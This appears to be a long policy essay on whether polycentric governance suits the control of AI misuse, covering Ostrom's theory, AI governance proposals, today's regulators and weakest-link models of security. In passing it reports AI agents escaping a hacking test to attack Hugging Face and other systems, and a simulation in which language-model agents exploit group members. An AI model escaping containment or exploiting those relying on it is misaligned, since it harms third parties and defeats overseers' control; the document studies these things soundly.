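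Defenders of polycentric systems also respond to concerns about power. Benjamin Sovacool argues that a narrow interest will find it harder to capture several levels of government than one. Elinor Ostrom similarly argued that when opportunists take over one centre, citizens and officials can use the others to correct the abuse.

This answers the charge of capture well but doesn't adequately address Lieberman's findings. Officials in the Eastern Cape could neglect their duties because so many other bodies shared them, and adding more bodies would have made that easier. Having many centres may well make officials harder to corrupt but also make it easier for them to avoid responsibility. Which effect matters more depends on whether the main danger is officials who serve the wrong people or officials who do nothing.

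The evidence does not settle whether polycentric systems perform better than centralised ones. Carlisle reads the recent comparative studies as suggesting that polycentric systems are more likely to adapt well. But single case studies still dominate the field, and a study of one troubled system can't show what a central authority would have done. Baldwin and colleagues also note that some scholars count effective coordination as part of what makes a system polycentric. That definition excludes badly coordinated systems from the comparison, which makes polycentric governance look better than it is. A fairer test would decide whether a system is polycentric from its legal structure and working links before looking at its results.

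### Conditions to check

Carlisle and Gruby's model and the research on decay suggest eight questions to put to any arrangement for controlling AI misuse:

1. Can each centre make its own rules in practice, or does a government, funder or dominant company decide for it?
2. Do the centres use safeguards that would fail for different reasons?
3. Does their combined authority cover the whole problem, and can a higher or wider body step in when a local one fails?
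4. Do common rules limit what every centre may do and allow new ones to join?
5. Do the centres tell each other about failures as well as successes?
6. When a safeguard fails, can an outsider tell who was responsible for it?
7. Can centres settle disputes quickly and cheaply, without sending every quarrel to the top?
8. Can weaker participants afford to take part, and can they object when a stronger one moves a decision to a forum that suits it?

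## Who has proposed polycentric governance for AI, and what do they claim?

An early proposal came from Indiana University, where the Ostroms had worked. In *Governing AI*, Shackelford and Dockery (2019) observed that state, national and international regulators were all considering rules for AI, with little sense of how their efforts could reinforce one another. They called for new forms of nested governance, particularly among the United States, the European Union and China, and looked to polycentric theory for lessons.

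They paid special attention to autonomous vehicles, which suit the theory well because cars crash often enough for regulators to compare different sets of rules, and city officials can see the results on their own streets. Nesting the United States, the EU and China, the three major AI powers, within a larger system would be harder. The nine Philippine irrigation associations that Elinor Ostrom described could form a federation because they all depended on one dam. The three powers have no higher-level body with a comparable job, and each would have to agree to create one.

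Writers on AI use the word "polycentric" in three ways. Some describe the scattered regulation that already exists, and others recommend spreading authority more widely. A newer group studies AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over several steps with little supervision, and asks what institutions the agents or their operators will form. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Mapping the existing regulators doesn't show that having many of them is good, and a simulation in which AI agents form groups doesn't show how a government should divide its powers.

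### Describing scattered regulation

Decker's *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union* describes the bodies around the EU's AI Act as polycentric. Its main example is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which Decker treats as a polycentric system embedded in a larger European one. Decker argues that such arrangements can widen participation, make regulation more responsive and encourage innovation. The supporting map of actors and relationships is preliminary, and it can show who deals with whom but not whether those dealings lead to any improvement.

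Scholars of international relations call this pattern a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with none of them in charge. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper about a new body linked to China's ambitions as a rule-maker, summarises a 2025 study that coded more than a hundred AI institutions. The study found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only weak differences in what they did. The last finding is a bad sign for anyone hoping that AI institutions will divide the work, as overlapping agencies usually had in the American police studies.

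Sceptics see AI governance as fragmented. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of Maas's 600-page book on the architectures of global AI governance, calls the field "emerging and fragmented" and remarks that the book never mentions an architect. The lack of an architect alone need not worry followers of the Ostroms, because West Basin had none either, though its water producers had a court that could bind them and a basin they all wanted to save.

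It is less clear that AI's regulators have a common problem. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the networks of terms that American, European and Chinese policymakers use, and concludes that the three "are not governing the same object". If so, governments might sign a global agreement on "AI safety" while meaning different things by it. But the study is about language, and governments that describe AI differently could still fear the same danger, such as a homemade pathogen.

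*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts that the term "regime complex" describes the governance of commercial AI reasonably well, but places strategic AI in "opposed security architectures", with American controls on chip exports on one side and China's drive for self-sufficiency on the other. The two rivals take each other into account, as the 1961 definition requires, though they do so to defeat each other's measures, which is not what the Ostroms had in mind.

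### Proposals to spread authority

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems have become centres of power because employers, banks and drivers now adjust their behaviour to the systems' outputs. They therefore count AI as a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. The term describes AI's role and does not imply that it is conscious. The four actors compete over five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what counts as knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. The proposal is meant to stop any one actor from dominating.

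They model their proposal on American federalism, dividing powers between two layers. In the distributed layer, communities could veto an AI deployment after assessing its effects, and open-source, public and private developers would compete. Any authority granted to an AI system would expire unless somebody renewed it. The central layer would include oversight bodies with subpoena powers, and it would ban AI decisions in matters such as criminal sentencing.

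Their plan is one of the most ambitious polycentric proposals for AI, but it leans towards central control for catastrophes. It includes a central layer because, in their words, "distributed systems handle systemic shocks poorly", and it would even allow temporary centralisation when rapid advances in AI create systemic risks.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are more optimistic about dispersal in the plan's discussion of global governance, where they write that a polycentric structure creates "resilience through redundancy". They cite Elinor Ostrom for this claim but do not test it on AI, and they leave case studies and simulations of their framework to future research.

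The phrase also covers both safeguards that a misuser must pass in sequence and safeguards that separate providers run in parallel. If an AI provider fails to refuse a request for help with a pathogen, a DNA synthesis company that screens the resulting order is a backup, because the misuser still has to get past it. A second AI provider's safeguards don't help, however good they are, because the misuser already has the answer. Anyone claiming that redundancy protects against misuse has to show that the backup safeguard stands between the misuser and the harm.

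Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that there are too many rules for companies to know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. They cite datasets listing more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations on AI, and more than 1,400 AI-related standards worldwide. Drawing on Ostrom's work on water and fisheries, they nevertheless favour networked governance over a single regulator. They propose interoperability, which means technical systems that can connect and rules that deliberately overlap, for instance because several countries write the same standard into law.

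Its evidence comes from four earlier efforts to make rules or systems compatible, in nanomaterials, European environmental data, telecommunications and the web. These cases are closer to AI than fisheries are. But making rules compatible does not ensure that a safeguard will hold when somebody tries to get round it. Faveri and colleagues do want to prevent "regulatory venue shopping", in which a company picks the most convenient jurisdiction. This is essentially the leakage problem that Ostrom discussed for climate policy.

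Interoperability also conflicts with redundancy. Ostrom's calculation about three independent fisheries depended on each authority choosing its own rules. If every country adopts the same standard for testing AI models, and the standard fails to detect a dangerous capability, every country will miss it. Common rules make it harder to exploit the gaps between regulators, but they make a shared mistake more likely. A proposal that claims both benefits needs to specify which rules should match and which should differ.

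Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Ostrom's work on communities that govern what they share, which the other proposals mostly leave out. The paper divides AI's resources into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including the tests used to evaluate models) and energy. It crosses these with Ostrom's eight design principles to make a grid of 40 cells in which to place institutions. A consortium of health organisations that trains a model together without pooling its raw data would typically have clear boundaries, good monitoring and a say for its members, but weak graduated sanctions. Public computing schemes tend to monitor well but give users little say.

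One objection is that models and datasets can't be overused like groundwater, because copying them leaves the original intact. Garrido-Merchán replies that the work of curating, hosting and documenting them is limited, and that they decay if people take without contributing. This is a fair point about shared benchmarks, which become useless once nobody maintains them. The paper also argues that the institutions that last pool several layers, because people who run an openly shared model on somebody else's computers still depend on the owner. However, the grid only classifies institutions, and filling in a cell does not show that the principle in it makes an AI commons work better.

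In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues reach similar recommendations from a different theory. They treat AI and society as a complex adaptive system, in which many interacting parts can produce sudden, unplanned changes. They warn that concentrating research in a few hands could block the feedback that would correct harmful developments. They endorse a proposal for a global AI observatory, possibly a network of regional offices, that would assess risks and keep a database of incidents. They also want governance with authority that national borders do not impede, so they too combine dispersed and central elements.

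### AI agents that form their own centres

A report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sorts AI agents by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, or several may agree on common rules. On the open internet there is no central authority, and whatever governance exists "emerges polycentrically". Polycentric governance in this sense is not guaranteed to have the courts and contracts that held Los Angeles County together.

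Other authors apply Ostrom's design principles directly to agents. *Governance by Design* (2026) compares the principles with 16 functions that a society of agents might need, and finds that the principles cover eight. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats the principles as pressures that favour cooperative behaviour in an evolving population. Both papers translate the theory, but neither shows whether it holds for AI.

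*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) includes polycentric oversight among its recommended principles and reports simulations of governance. In the simulations, too little governance can let one side dominate, and too much can suppress development. These results concern the amount of governance rather than who supplies it, so they don't test the case for having many centres.

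*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a more useful kind of experiment, in which researchers place matched populations of AI agents under different institutions and compare the results. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) describes a similar experiment. It tested one mechanism from the Ostroms' work on cities, which is the pressure customers exert by leaving a provider, as Lakewood could have left Los Angeles County.

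In their game, an agent can bear a fixed cost *κ* alone or join a group of *m* members who split it. Ordinary members give up control to the group's leader, or centre, which lowers their payoff by *ℓ* per round. The centre can then exploit a member by taking *d* from it each round. Members are locked in for *L* rounds, after which an exploited member leaves with probability *α*. The game continues after each round with probability *δ*.

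Joining pays only if the group is large enough for the saving, *κ* − *κ*/*m*, to cover *ℓ*. But the larger the group, the less the centre loses when one member goes. In a group of three, a departure raises the centre's share of the cost from a third to a half. In a group of eight, it rises only from an eighth to a seventh. Fear of losing a member deters exploitation when:

$$\alpha\,\delta^{L}\,\frac{\kappa}{m(m-1)} \ge d\,(1-\delta^{L})$$

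The left side represents the centre's expected loss after the lock-in ends, and the right side its gain during the lock-in. The researchers set *κ* = 1, *ℓ* = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, *δ* = 0.99, *L* = 5 and *α* = 1. With these values, a group is worth joining only if it has at least three members, and the threat of exit works only if it has at most seven. The game has 30 agents, so at least five centres are needed for all of them to belong to groups within these limits. Several centres are needed because the threat of exit would not constrain the leader of one big group, even though such a group would save the most money.

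The agents did not settle into that arrangement. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations in which GPT-6 Luna, a small language model, made the agents' decisions. Half began with all agents in one group and half with all agents independent. Two or more groups of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods. Groups repeatedly grew too large, exploited their members, lost them and formed again.

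Centres also took 92 percent of the savings from cooperation when the agents had started out independent. When the agents had started in one group, centres took 104 percent, so the ordinary members would have done better on their own.

Requiring every exploited member to leave failed to deter exploitation, because centres could attract replacements and some of the old members came back. When the researchers gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same 1,988 decisions that Luna had faced as a centre, Sol began new exploitation in 42 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for Luna. Where only Sol exploited, its written explanations emphasised that new members would replace the old, while Luna's emphasised higher future costs. The researchers note that these explanations don't establish what caused the decisions.

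Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish *structural polycentricity*, where authority is spread over several centres, from *behavioural diversity*, where those centres act differently in the same situation. The distinction matters beyond their game because ten centres that run on the same AI model may look independent but make the same mistake. The experiment didn't measure whether they do. It used only five random seeds and an artificial game, so its percentages shouldn't be taken as predictions. Still, it did test an Ostrom mechanism on AI systems, and the mechanism performed worse than the simple theory suggested.

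### Which proposals address misuse?

The main proposals borrow different mechanisms and aim them at different problems:

| Proposal | Main mechanism | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Shackelford and Dockery | Nested layers of government | Safe and equitable development |
| Decker | Cooperation among independent bodies | Responsive regulation and innovation |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Rival centres that check each other | Concentrated power |
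| Faveri and colleagues | Coordinated rules and standards | Trade and the burden of compliance |
| Garrido-Merchán | The eight design principles | Access to shared resources |
| LaForge and colleagues | Feedback and shared information | Inequality, instability and corporate power |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | The threat of exit | Leaders who exploit their members |

None of these proposals focuses mainly on people who set out to do harm with an AI model. LaForge and colleagues list ease of misuse among the features that make AI hard to govern, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues assign the prevention of catastrophic risks to their central layer. In the Australian report, Reid and colleagues do not examine cases in which the human behind an agent breaks the agreed rules. That limit is reasonable in a guide for organisations deploying agents, but it excludes most misuse.

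The mechanisms may not carry over to AI, either. Exit can discipline a leader because the members who leave are the ones being exploited. The victims of an attack planned with a provider's model may never have been its customers, in which case they cannot leave, and the customer who used the model to plan the attack has every reason to stay.

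## Which bodies control AI misuse today, and do they work as a system?

Proposals for polycentric AI governance contain little about misuse, but many bodies already try to control it. At the start of 2023, almost the only controls were providers' own rules and ordinary criminal law. By December 2026, government laboratories in Britain and the United States were testing new models for dangerous abilities. The European Commission could fine a provider or make it withdraw a model. California had a law in force on catastrophic AI risks, and similar laws were coming in New York and Illinois. Different governments added these controls at different times, and nobody planned how they would fit together.

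### What the companies promised in 2023

In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Several of the eight commitments concerned misuse. The companies promised to have testers act as attackers and try to get a model's help with weapons or hacking, to tell governments and each other about any dangers they found, and to protect their unreleased weights (the model's parameters). Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the provider watching.

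Breaking these promises carried no penalty, and the White House set up no way to check on them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept their word. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Each of the 16 companies earned a point on an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team then discussed the rest.

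| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 50–53% | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 37–43% | Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53 percent. The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The weakest results were on protecting weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent and its results section as 22.9 percent. The individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

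The scores on sharing information are the most interesting for polycentric theory. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, so counting memberships would have given them all full marks. But only seven earned the point for belonging to a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

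The scores measure what companies disclose, not what they do. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this gets a zero, and there are decent security reasons for not disclosing it. Some high scores also mean little. The companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-made sound and images, partly because those that made neither passed automatically. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the companies would have acted the same way without making any promises.

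AI companies made new voluntary promises at the White House in September 2026. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* describes them as covering internal evaluations, external audits and board oversight.

### Providers and government testers

A provider is the body closest to the misuser. Its usage policy is part of its contract with each customer, and it can enforce that policy by refusing requests or closing accounts. Most of the largest providers also publish a safety framework that describes the dangers they will test for and the safeguards they will apply before releasing a model. A provider can rewrite its framework, and it judges its own compliance unless a law requires otherwise.

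AI developers told members of the British parliament that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former employees also described contracts and financial pressures that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

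Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests the most powerful models before release. It has an international reputation for this work but no legal right to see a model, so it depends on developers' cooperation. The parliamentary committee counted ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no power to stop an unsafe release, no duty to report incidents, and inadequate protection against models whose release cannot be reversed. The committee proposed a separate regulator that could pause risky training, block a model's deployment or suspend a service.

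So far the government has offered the institute more money but not more power. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million in the October 2026 budget. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers are also considering using a cyber security bill to strengthen protection against AI threats. They have not yet settled the details.

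The institute may not be a centre in Carlisle's terms, because a centre has to make rules. The institute can tell a developer that its model helps people make weapons, but it cannot require the developer to act.

Its American counterpart, which has a similar job, began as the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and has a role in the federal government's voluntary framework for testing them before release.

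In October 2026, the news website The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the moves to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected CAISSI's capacity and independence. A tester that answers directly to the president's advisers may get a quicker response to its warnings, but may also find it harder to publish results that embarrass them.

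### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator legal power over providers. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, have outside experts test the models, monitor them after release and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these providers lists chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to assess, so their duties cover misuse.

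The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would stop a provider offering the model in Europe, but it could not delete copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

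The staff is small for such large powers. Days before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered safety, outside testing and monitoring, and the other copyright and training data. More than 30 companies received requests, including several from China, according to finanzen.at's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

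The first serious test of the Act has come from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases where its models had entered other organisations' systems. These events were not misuse, because nobody asked the models to do this, but the Commission would rely on many of the same powers and reporting duties if a person directed such attacks.

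It is not yet clear whether the Act applies. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) dispute its reach. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. By mid-October the Commission had asked questions but had not found a breach or imposed a sanction.

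Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned selling or using AI systems to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This rule addresses what people do with AI, whereas most of the Act's duties on powerful models fall on the companies that supply them.

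### American states and China

The United States has no comparable federal law, although several bills would create one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law covers misuse that poses a catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One qualifying cause is a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Using a model to scam pensioners falls well outside this definition.

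*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind the law. Companies know far more than officials about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to verify it. The law is partly meant to gather information for later, perhaps stricter rules. This is close to the Ostroms' idea of learning by experiment, provided the reports show what went wrong before the harm becomes too great.

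New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it and is still hiring lawyers. According to Tam, in *United States*, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

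States can also use older laws. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that state attorneys general have generally used consumer protection law to sue AI companies, often over harmful conversations with chatbots. A few have filed or are considering actions over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites.

China regulated public AI services earlier and makes providers do more to police their users. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds a customer using its service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep records and report the activity to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Regulators can order a provider to correct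 a breach and, in serious cases, suspend its service.

That reporting duty is broader than California's because it does not depend on a catastrophe. But much of the Chinese system targets banned political content, so its existence is little evidence of how well it would detect someone designing a pathogen. The measures also exempt developers who don't offer their systems to the public in mainland China.

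### Police and export officials

Police and prosecutors deal directly with people who misuse AI. Fraud, computer intrusion and making biological weapons are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI, and the penalties include prison. But an investigation usually begins with a victim, an informant or a suspicious purchase, which may be too late for the worst kinds of misuse.

In November 2026, the US Justice Department announced a task force to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The founding memorandum names misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters as a target. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says that the task force will also keep the department's offices from interfering with each other's work, and that its practical effect is not yet known.

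Export law acts at an earlier stage, by restricting who can buy the advanced chips that large models need. American officials still have considerable discretion over sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped. In November the department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

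These rules may slow a foreign company or government that wants to train a large model, but they do little to stop a person who runs an existing model on a few chips or opens an account with a provider.

The controls in force or awaiting a start date in early December 2026 compare as follows:

| Control | What it can require, and of whom | Sanction | Does it cover misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' policies | Customers must follow the usage policy | Refused requests, closed accounts | Yes, on the provider's own service |
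| UK AI Security Institute and US CAISSI | Nothing without the developer's agreement | None | Yes, in what they test for |
| EU AI Act | Testing, monitoring and incident reports from providers of the most capable models | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, restriction or recall | Yes, mostly through providers |
| State laws | Published frameworks and incident reports from large developers; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Catastrophic misuse, through developers |
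| Chinese measures | Providers of public services must act against illegal use and report it | Orders to correct, suspended service | Yes, through providers |
| Criminal law | Everyone must refrain from the crime | Prison, fines | Yes, usually after an attempt or harm |
| US export law | Sellers need licences for advanced chips | Fines, prison, lost trading rights | Only indirectly |

### Do the controls pass the 1961 test?

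Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren argued that independent decision-making centres form a system to the extent that they take one another into account, contract with one another and have a way to settle conflicts. The bodies that control AI misuse meet each of these conditions only in some places.

American states influence each other's AI laws. Singer and colleagues write that California's law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says that the three laws together have created a de facto national standard for reporting incidents. A developer can therefore prepare for all three in much the same way, but similar laws may also have the same gaps.

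Information moves less reliably between providers and the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, said in November 2026 that companies had been reporting incidents but that her officials still lacked an overall picture. They had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The AI Office had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A regulator can't do much to contain an incident it learns about from the press, and deliberate misuse could be harder still to track because the person responsible will try to hide it.

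Agreements link some of the centres. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave the US institute, a public laboratory, access to their models, much as Lakewood's contract gave the city access to the county's patrol cars. In October 2026, the British institute was evaluating the latest models after working with developers and the American government.

Under the agreements, the British institute has no legal right to insist on testing a model if the developer refuses, and it cannot get that model from another supplier. Lakewood was better protected because it could have gone to court or hired someone else if the county had stopped sending patrol cars. The parliamentary committee also found that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access. This kind of cooperation is most likely to fail when a test threatens to delay a valuable product.

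The test of settling conflicts gives the most uneven result. In the United States, opponents of a state law can challenge it in court, as the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both did over an AI law that Colorado passed in 2024. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026), so the case produced no decision that other states could follow.

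A similar dispute in Utah never went before a judge or mediator. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. Lobbying is a normal part of politics, but here the stronger party prevailed without having to persuade a neutral decision-maker.

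Congress has not yet settled how far states may go in regulating AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December on a debate in which Fiefia himself accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Conflicts between countries are harder to resolve. European courts can decide whether the Commission has applied the AI Act too broadly, but their rulings do not bind the U.S. or Chinese governments. If the United States objected to a European recall of an American model, it would be difficult to name a court whose decision both sides would accept.

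New coordinating bodies do not necessarily help with this condition. The Justice Department's task force settles disputes between offices that already answer to the attorney general, so it works more within one centre than between separate ones. The EU's arrangements are a better example of links between centres, because national authorities and the AI Office divide enforcement of the AI Act. Decker argues that such polycentric arrangements complement the EU's existing levels of government.

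McGinnis's term "proto-polycentric" describes the present controls fairly well, because the bodies involved overlap and adjust to one another but have not produced an overarching order. American states come closest to one, since they borrow each other's rules and share a constitution and courts. Relations between AI providers and government testers depend heavily on goodwill, and relations between the major powers are weaker still.

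The adjustment has also focused on disclosure. Regulators in California, New York and Brussels all want developers to disclose what they tested and what went wrong. This is useful, but it only indirectly helps to stop a particular person who is trying to build a weapon.

### Who falls outside these controls?

People who run open-weight models on their own computers are the largest group that no AI regulator or provider can supervise. Criminal law still applies to them. A company that screens synthetic DNA orders might also notice a dangerous one, but only if the person's plan requires buying DNA.

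Many of the American rules don't apply to smaller developers. California's main duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These limits spare start-ups a good deal of paperwork, but they rest on the assumption that danger increases with size, which becomes less true as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power.

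A company that hosts a model built by someone else may be covered by neither the rules for developers nor those for customers. WilmerHale expects Congress to look more closely at firms that host Chinese open-weight models. The original developer may be beyond the reach of American law, while the host may know little about how the model was trained or tested.

Governments can misuse AI themselves. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. American prosecutors can charge a foreign intelligence officer who uses a model to attack a hospital, but they can't arrest him while his own government protects him.

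## Is defence against misuse like protecting a commons?

The gaps in today's controls on AI matter far more if safeguards combine like sections of a flood wall than if they combine like sewage treatment plants along a river. When one town stops treating its sewage, the water gets dirtier, but the other towns' plants still do some good. With a flood wall, the whole valley may flood if one landowner lets his stretch collapse, however well his neighbours maintain theirs.

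### Three ways for efforts to combine

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer made this difference precise with an imaginary island called Anarchia. It is round and low-lying, and each citizen owns a wedge running from the centre to the sea. There is no government, so each citizen decides how high to build the dike on his own coast. Everyone's protection then depends on the lowest section, as Caparrós, Blanco and Finus explain in *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (2025), so extra height elsewhere is wasted.

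Hirshleifer compared the dikes with two other cases. If *x*ᵢ is what person *i* contributes and *X* is the protection everyone gets, the three rules are:

$$\text{Sum:}\quad X = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$$

$$\text{Minimum:}\quad X = \min(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

$$\text{Maximum:}\quad X = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

Cuts in carbon dioxide follow the sum rule, since a tonne warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. The dikes follow the minimum rule, and economists call them a weakest-link good. A search for a vaccine follows the maximum rule, or "best shot", since one laboratory's success is enough.

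The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer security and worked out whose costs and benefits determine how secure a system will be. In his model, *P*(*X*) is the probability that the system holds. Person *i* gains *v*ᵢ if it does and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort, so the expected payoff is:

$$u_i = v_i P(X) - c_i x_i$$

Each person is willing to add effort until the benefit of another unit falls to its cost, which happens when *v*ᵢ*P*′(*X*) = *c*ᵢ. People with a higher ratio of benefit to cost therefore want more security. Under both the sum rule and the maximum rule, the person with the highest ratio makes all the effort and everyone else free rides. Under the minimum rule, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest contribution, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level of security for everyone.

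Suppose three AI providers each value protection at 1, and a unit of effort costs two of them 0.01 and the third 0.5. Suppose also that the probability of protection at effort *X* is *P*(*X*) = 1 − *e*⁻ˣ, so each extra unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. A self-interested provider with unit cost *c*ᵢ stops adding effort when the probability of protection reaches 1 − *c*ᵢ, which is 99 percent for the first two and 50 percent for the third.

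| Rule | Whose ratio of benefit to cost sets the level | Protection if each provider chooses for itself | Protection that is best for the three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The highest | 99% | 99.7% |
| Maximum | The highest | 99% | 99.7% |
| Minimum | The lowest | 50% at most | 83% |

Even the best joint plan gives less protection under the minimum rule, because it requires effort from the provider for which effort is expensive. (These figures count only what protection is worth to the providers. Including everyone else who might be hurt would raise the best level in every row.)

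Varian also found that when costs vary from person to person, adding members makes a system more secure under the sum rule and less secure under the minimum rule. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both someone with very low costs and someone with very high ones. Whether having many centres improves safety therefore depends partly on which rule applies.

### Which rule do AI safeguards follow?

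Elinor Ostrom's argument that one city's emissions cuts help even if its neighbours do nothing depended on the sum rule. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) reports that economists who study environmental treaties have made the same assumption. The paper treats measures against money laundering as a weakest-link case. A criminal with cash to hide needs only one careless bank, however strict the others are.

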